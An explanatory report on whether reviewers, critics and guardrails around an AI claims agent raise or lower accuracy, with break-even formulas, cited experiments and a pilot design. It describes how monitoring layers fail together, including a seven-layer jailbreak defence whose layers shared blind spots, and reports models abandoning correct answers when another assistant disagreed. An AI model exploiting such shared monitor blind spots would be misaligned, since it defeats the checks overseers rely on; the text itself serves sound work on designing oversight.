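By the net-change formula, a check raises the share of right decisions only if p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d. Solving for p gives the break-even point:

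p > d / (r + d).

The check in the first worked example repairs 40% of wrong decisions (r) and spoils 3% of correct ones (d), so it repairs more decisions than it spoils only when the agent's error rate is above 0.03/0.43, or about 7%. Among 1,000 claims with 100 errors, it repaired 40 decisions and spoiled 27. With a better agent that gets only 50 wrong, it would repair 20 and spoil 28 or 29. An insurer that upgrades its agent may therefore have to remove a check that used to help.

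The same condition can be written as a ratio: r must be more than (1 − p)/p times as large as d.

| Base error rate | r must be more than this many times d | Highest d that a perfect r could offset |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 33% |
| 10% | 9 | 11% |
| 5% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0% |

The last column assumes that the check corrects every wrong decision. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that even then, a check on a system that is right 95% of the time lowers accuracy if it changes more than one in 19 right decisions to wrong ones.

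Models often fall short of the required ratio. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with a text meant to settle the answer, and then told them that another assistant, a specialist in the field, had reached the opposite answer. All five models changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but their accuracy still fell by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

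In a smaller test, the specialist also gave a short argument. GPT-4o-mini corrected 70% of its wrong answers but changed 27.7% of its right answers to wrong ones. Because 91.8% of its first answers had been right, its accuracy fell by almost 20 points. However, the specialist contradicted every answer, while a useful reviewer would object mainly to wrong ones.

A check can correct a large share of wrong answers and still lower overall accuracy. Reitich had small models solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading another model's worked solutions. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers, about 40%, but got 114 of the 419 problems it had solved correctly wrong, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral read Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and got only 10 of the 173 problems it had solved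 correctly wrong.

A check that looks worthwhile at the average error rate can still do more harm than good on some kinds of claim. Suppose 800 of the insurer's 1,000 claims are routine, with 5% errors, and 200 are disputed, with 30% errors. If r is 40% and d is 3% for both kinds, the check repairs 16 routine claims and spoils 23, a net loss of 7. Among the disputed claims, it repairs 24 and spoils 4, a net gain of 20. Checking only the disputed claims therefore gives a net gain of 20 instead of 13, with a fifth as many checks.

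Choosing which cases to check helps less when most cases benefit from the check. In *Return or Revise?* (2026), models drafted answers to factual questions and could then revise them using retrieved documents. On one set of questions, 47.4% of the drafts were right. Revising every draft raised this to 58.3%, and using a program to choose which drafts to revise raised it to 58.9%. Perfect choices would have raised it to 62.4%.

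### When the two mistakes have different costs

The break-even point changes if spoiling a right decision costs more than repairing a wrong one saves. If it costs w times as much, the check is worth having only if

p > w·d / (r + w·d).

If r stays at 40% and d at 3%, increasing w from 1 to 3 raises the break-even point from 7% to about 18%. For an agent that errs on 10% of claims, the check repairs 40 decisions in every 1,000 and spoils 27, but those 27 now do enough harm to cancel out 81 repairs. A weight of 3 could suit an insurer that loses customers when it wrongly cuts a payment, but saves only the overpaid amount when it corrects an overpayment.

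The weight w can also be below 1. If a repaired decision usually stops a large payment to a fraudster and a spoiled one only delays a small payment, w might be 0.2. The break-even point then falls to about 1.5%.

The insurer also has to count the cost of the check. Suppose each repair saves €900, each spoiled decision costs €900, and having a claims handler check a claim costs €15. Over 1,000 claims, the net gain of 13 right decisions is worth €11,700 but the reviews cost €15,000, so the check loses €3,300 even though it raises accuracy. The agent would have to get about 11% of claims wrong for the check to pay for itself. With a reviewing model that costs a cent per claim, that threshold would stay close to the original 7%.

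### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic to predict failures, using 7,636 steps from earlier runs by AI agents. The critic was accurate but small, with 0.6 billion parameters. When it put the chance of failure above 60%, a program either undid the agent's last action so that the agent could try again or added a warning. The program could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. The team tested four arrangements, pairing each type of intervention with either the critic's original probabilities or recalibrated ones.

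The tests used three agents and three sets of tasks. HotPotQA has questions that require facts from several documents, GAIA has varied assistant tasks such as searching the web, and ALFWorld has simulated household chores. The table gives average success rates without the critic and under the best of the four arrangements.

| Tasks | Agent | Without critic | Best with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
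| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% |
| GAIA (30) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The critic helped only with the household chores, where the agents failed 84% to 94% of the time without it. Of the three gains, only Qwen's, at 2.8 points, was statistically significant. The critic did not always help agents that failed often, since Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA tasks without it and even more with it.

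Every spoiled run that the team analysed went wrong because the critic intervened in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have answered correctly straight away. In one example, an agent immediately identified the star of the sitcom "Roseanne" who appears in the film "Scream 2". The critic objected, so the agent started a search, and the critic objected to the search too. The agent ran out of steps without giving an answer. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax's runs that ended this way rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

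One remedy is to stop the critic from intervening early in a run, but this can also remove its benefit. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that not intervening in the first two steps recovers 2 to 3 points on the question-answering tasks. When they allowed interventions only after the fifth step, however, Qwen's gain on the household chores disappeared.

The critic's interruptions worked little better than random ones. In one comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded 57% of the time without interruptions, 51% with the critic's interruptions, and 49% when a program interrupted it at random about as often. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the small one, probably because both were trained on the same limited set of runs.

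Even perfect prediction would have helped only modestly. If the critic had interrupted only runs that were going to fail, d would have been zero and the gain would have been p·r. On HotPotQA, the team estimated this gain at 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Qwen failed 43% of the time, so a 7.7-point gain means that undoing and retrying rescued about 18% of its failing runs. Better prediction cannot raise this rescue rate, because it depends on what the agent does after an interruption.

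### Choosing among finished attempts

Letting the agent finish two attempts and choosing the better one had more potential than interrupting it. If the better attempt had always been chosen, success on HotPotQA would have risen by 11.0 points for Qwen, 6.7 for GLM and 11.0 for MiniMax. An interruption can derail a run that was going well, but a second attempt leaves the first one intact. The result is wrong only if both attempts fail or the chooser picks the one that failed.

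Two attempts by the same agent often fail on the same questions. If Qwen's attempts had been independent, at least one would have been right on 82% of questions (1 − 0.43²), but the actual figure was 68%.

The gain also depends on how often the chooser picks the right attempt. If each of two attempts is right 57% of the time and at least one is right 68% of the time, exactly one is right on about 22% of questions. Choosing at random on those questions gains nothing, and choosing correctly 60% of the time gains only about 2 points. When Vasudev and colleagues used their critic as the chooser, it picked the right attempt in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen, too few cases to judge it. The full 11-point gain requires a chooser that is always right, so it is an upper limit, as the 7.7 points are for interruption.

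A claims agent can prepare two complete proposals before the insurer pays anything, and ordinary code can compare both with the policy. The method does not suit actions that take effect immediately, such as ordering a builder or emailing the policyholder.

### Block, retry, warn or refer

An insurer can respond to an objection in four ways, each with different effects on r and d.

| Response | Wrong decisions | Right decisions |
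|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops every flagged error but repairs none | Every false alarm stops a right decision |
| Retry | Repairs the flagged errors that the agent then gets right | Spoils those that the agent changes |
| Warn | Repairs errors only if the agent acts on the warning | Spoils decisions only if the agent acts on a false alarm |
| Refer | Repairs the flagged errors that a person gets right | Spoils those that the person changes, and delays the rest |

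Blocking alone stops the €4,100 from going out, but the policyholder still doesn't have her €3,200. By the definition used here, r is zero, so the insurer should count stopped errors separately and decide what stopping one is worth. Blocking suits payments that nobody could recover. It can also interrupt legitimate work. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports that 55 of 300 runs in a test of a guardrail for coding agents left some harmless work unfinished.

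Telling the agent why its action was blocked seems to reduce the damage. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on five Qwen models in simulated customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies. A program checked each action against written rules and blocked any that broke them. Without the program, the agents completed 72.7% of their tasks but carried out at least 33 forbidden actions.

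With the program, the agents carried out none, but they completed only 68.9% of tasks when it gave no reason for a block and 70.9% when it named the broken rule and added a hint. The difference between those two rates could be due to chance. The hints led the agents to retry blocked actions less often, and the share of blocked actions that they later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

With a retry, the recovery rate (r) is the share of errors that the reviewer flags multiplied by the share of those that the agent then repairs. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured both for ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The agents' own checks detected 61% of their wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49% of those, so the recovery rate was about 30%. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*,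 found that when a model rejected a wrong answer during debate or self-review, its new answer was also wrong 53% to 94% of the time.

A retry can also hide how poor a reviewer is if the agent ignores most of the reviewer's objections. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad maths problems and got 52 right. Either the same model or gpt-oss-20b, a model from another developer, then reviewed each solution, and Gemini revised any the reviewer rejected.

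| Reviewer | Wrong answers flagged (of 48) | Repaired | Right answers flagged (of 52) | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 41 | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

Self-review flagged more errors but led to fewer repairs. It also wrongly flagged 18 of the right answers, or 35%. Gemini kept its answer in 15 of those cases and switched to a wrong one in the other three, so d, the share of right answers spoiled, was only 6%. An insurer that blocked every flagged answer would have stopped all 18 right ones. With the same reviewer, an agent that changed its answers more readily could also spoil many more right answers.

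The effect of a warning depends on its wording and on the agent. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning on HotPotQA with an explanation written for the specific case, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without a critic, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Tang and Lin also found that GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its right answers when an unnamed assistant disagreed, and 16.9% when the assistant was described as a specialist. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 7.8% of its answers when a specialist disagreed, but only 1.4% when it was also told that the specialist might be wrong, though this warning may have prevented useful changes too. Telling three models to change an answer only if the text supported the change cut the number of spoiled answers from 171 to 76. The instruction helped less when the objection came with an argument.

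Referral to a person can give a high r and a low d if that person is good at the task. Suppose a reviewer flags 70 of 100 errors and 90 of 900 right decisions, and a claims handler settles 90% of the flagged claims correctly. The handler repairs 63 errors and spoils 9 right decisions, so r is 63% and d is 1%. At €15 each, the 160 referrals cost €2,400. If the handler tends to accept the agent's figure, r will be lower.

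An insurer can combine these responses. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a program can pass an action, block it, or send the agent a description of the problem and let it try again. After a set number of failed attempts, the program blocks the action permanently and sends a person the full history.

A limit on retries is important because repeated blocking can use up all of an agent's steps. In *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* (Ziegler, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find and summarise files while a supervising program blocked any repeat of a failed action. Ziegler made the agent's tools fail temporarily when supervision became stricter, so the program sometimes blocked the action the agent needed. In the harshest setting, the agent's success rate fell from 83% to 33%, but it recovered to 75% when the program eased off after such failures. The faults were artificial and there were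 only six tasks, so the experiment does not show how common this problem is.

### Two stages of checking

An insurer with two reviewers has to choose whether one objection is enough to stop a decision. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes the same choice in medicine, where a diagnosis may require two positive tests or only one. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. The first reviewer flags 70% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, and the second flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 15% of the right ones.

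If the stages are independent, 56% of the errors (0.7 × 0.8) and 1.5% of the right decisions (0.1 × 0.15) are flagged by both stages. The share flagged by at least one stage is 94% of the errors (1 − 0.3 × 0.2) and 23.5% of the right decisions (1 − 0.9 × 0.85).

| Rule | Errors stopped | Right decisions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 70 | 90 |
| Stage two alone | 80 | 135 |
| Both must object | 56 | 14 |
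| Either may object | 94 | 212 |

If the insurer simply blocks every stopped payment, requiring both stages to object is safer, because letting either stage object would stop more than twice as many right decisions as wrong ones. If a claims handler settles every stopped claim, letting either stage object may be better. It adds about 236 referrals, which cost €3,540 at €15 each, and stops 38 more errors. That is about €93 per extra error, which is worth paying if the handler corrects most of them and each would have cost €900.

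These results assume that the stages err independently. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, this assumption is common in medicine, partly because manufacturers rarely report how their tests depend on one another. An insurer that rents two reviewing models also lacks this information, and models often err on the same cases.

To allow for this, the insurer can reuse the formula for errors that two models have in common, replacing each model's error rate with the proportion of decisions that each stage flags. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* makes the same kind of adjustment for two tests for a disease in sheep. The insurer does the calculation once for wrong decisions and once for right ones. The next table shows wrong decisions stopped, followed by right decisions stopped.

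| How the stages' flags are related | Both must object | Either may object |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 56 and 14 | 94 and 212 |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 63 and 52 | 87 and 173 |
| As much overlap as possible | 70 and 90 | 80 and 135 |

If the stages have a correlation of 0.4, stopping a decision only when both object stops nearly four times as many right decisions as it would if the stages were independent. Stopping a decision when either stage objects misses 13 errors instead of 6. If the stages overlap as much as possible, the first rule gives the same result as stage one alone, and the second gives the same result as stage two alone.

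The insurer should therefore measure stage two on the decisions that reach it. If both stages must object, stage two only has to read the 160 decisions that stage one flagged, which saves money. But a right decision that looked suspicious to one reviewer will often look suspicious to the next. With a correlation of 0.4, stage two would flag about 58% of the right decisions that reached it, compared with 15% of right decisions in general. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes how a second test is also more likely to miss cases that the first test missed. Here, stage two would catch only about 56% of the errors that stage one had missed, instead of 80%.

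Correlations of this size do occur. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a test of a seven-layer defence against attempts to make a model break its safety rules. In all fifteen pairs of layers that the test could measure, the two layers failed together more often than expected by chance, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.75. Almost all of these correlations disappeared among attacks of similar difficulty, so the layers mostly shared a weakness to the hardest attacks.

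Adding stages cannot fix a blind spot that all of them share. Suppose 15 of the 100 errors are anchored payments that no reviewing model recognises, and the two stages still catch 70 and 80 errors, all among the other 85. If the stages are independent on those 85, and an objection from either is enough to stop a decision, together they stop 84 errors instead of 94. No number of similar stages could stop more than 85. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives a general ceiling of this kind. A second stage of a different type, such as code that recalculates the payment, could catch the other 15. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the safeguards around AI agents fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

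If the stages change decisions instead of just flagging them, the insurer has to test the whole sequence. Reitich measured two successive steps separately and combined their rates to predict final accuracy on new problems. For one type of problem, the prediction was off by 12 points.

### A pilot on settled claims

Vasudev and colleagues recommend trying a check on 50 to 100 tasks before using it. In their pilot on 50 household chores, Qwen's failure rate was above the break-even point of about 82%, so they predicted a gain, and they found one in the test on all 202 chores.

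That pilot is less conclusive than it looks. The reported percentages are consistent with three runs of each chore, in which the check turned 16 failures into successes and 9 successes into failures. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. A pilot this small can reveal that a check is very harmful, but it can't confirm a modest benefit.

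For the claims agent, a pilot could work as follows.

1. Collect settled claims with known correct payments, in the same mix as the insurer normally receives. Include versions with and without known triggers.
2. Run the agent once on each claim and store its proposals.
3. Apply the check to the stored proposals and follow each one to its final payment, including any retries and referrals.
4. Score the payments before and after the check by the same rule, and count all four outcomes.
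5. Calculate r, d, the break-even point and the uncertainty, then add the costs.

If the check asks the agent to reconsider, the insurer should also send the same proposals back with a neutral request and no objection, to see how many answers change just because the model answers again. Tang and Lin included this control.

Total accuracy before and after a check doesn't show how many answers the check repaired and how many it spoiled. In the school maths test, self-review reduced GPT-4's right answers from 191 to 183 out of 200. Reitich points out that these totals fit anything from 8 spoiled answers and no repairs to 17 spoiled answers and 9 repairs, so r, the share of wrong answers repaired, could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

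Suppose the insurer's pilot covers 400 claims and gives these invented results.

| | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without it (40) | 16 | 24 |
| Right without it (360) | 349 | 11 |

Here r is 40% and d is about 3%, but both are uncertain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for shares in small tests. The 95% Wilson intervals are 26% to 55% for r and 1.7% to 5.4% for d.

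The net gain is 5 claims, or 1.25 percentage points. With R repaired decisions, S spoiled ones and n claims, its standard error is about

√(R + S − (R − S)²/n) / n,

or 1.3 points here. The 95% interval for the net gain therefore runs from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 3.8, and the insurer cannot yet tell whether the check helps.

To have an 80% chance of confirming a gain of 1.3 points, the insurer would need to run about 3,100 claims both with and without the check. If it used different claims for each, it would need about 7,900 per group. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar advantage in comparing models on the same questions, with a typical efficiency gain of 2.15 times.

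A pilot with human reviewers can save money by including a higher share of wrong proposals than the agent normally makes. The insurer could run the agent on thousands of settled claims, then have handlers review 200 of its wrong proposals and 1,000 of its right ones. It would calculate r and d separately and put them into the net-change formula with the agent's normal error rate. If r were 40% and d 3%, the interval for the net gain would run from about 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points. But as with planted errors, handlers might check more carefully than usual.

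Serious harm is much easier to detect. If the agent errs on 10% of claims, a check that spoils more than 11% of right decisions can't raise accuracy. If a check spoils 25 of the first 100 right proposals, the interval for d is about 18% to 34%, all of it above 11%, so the insurer can stop the pilot there. A check that spoils nothing at first may still do harm. Tanveer's second reviewer spoiled none of 52 right answers, but the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

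The pilot's results apply only to the system and claims that the insurer tested. Even small changes to what a model reads can affect how often it makes mistakes. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 working programs, and it broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when it also received material written by Mistral. In another of Reitich's tests, rates averaged over easy and hard arithmetic problems predicted results poorly when the mix changed. Using a separate rate for each level of difficulty roughly halved the average prediction error.

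The insurer should therefore repeat the pilot whenever it changes the agent, the reviewer or their instructions, or when the mix of claims changes. Tang and Lin recommend recording the model, the date and the test procedure with the results, because a provider can change a model that an insurer rents over the internet. Reusing the same settled claims in each pilot makes the results easier to compare, as long as nobody trains or adjusts the agent on them.
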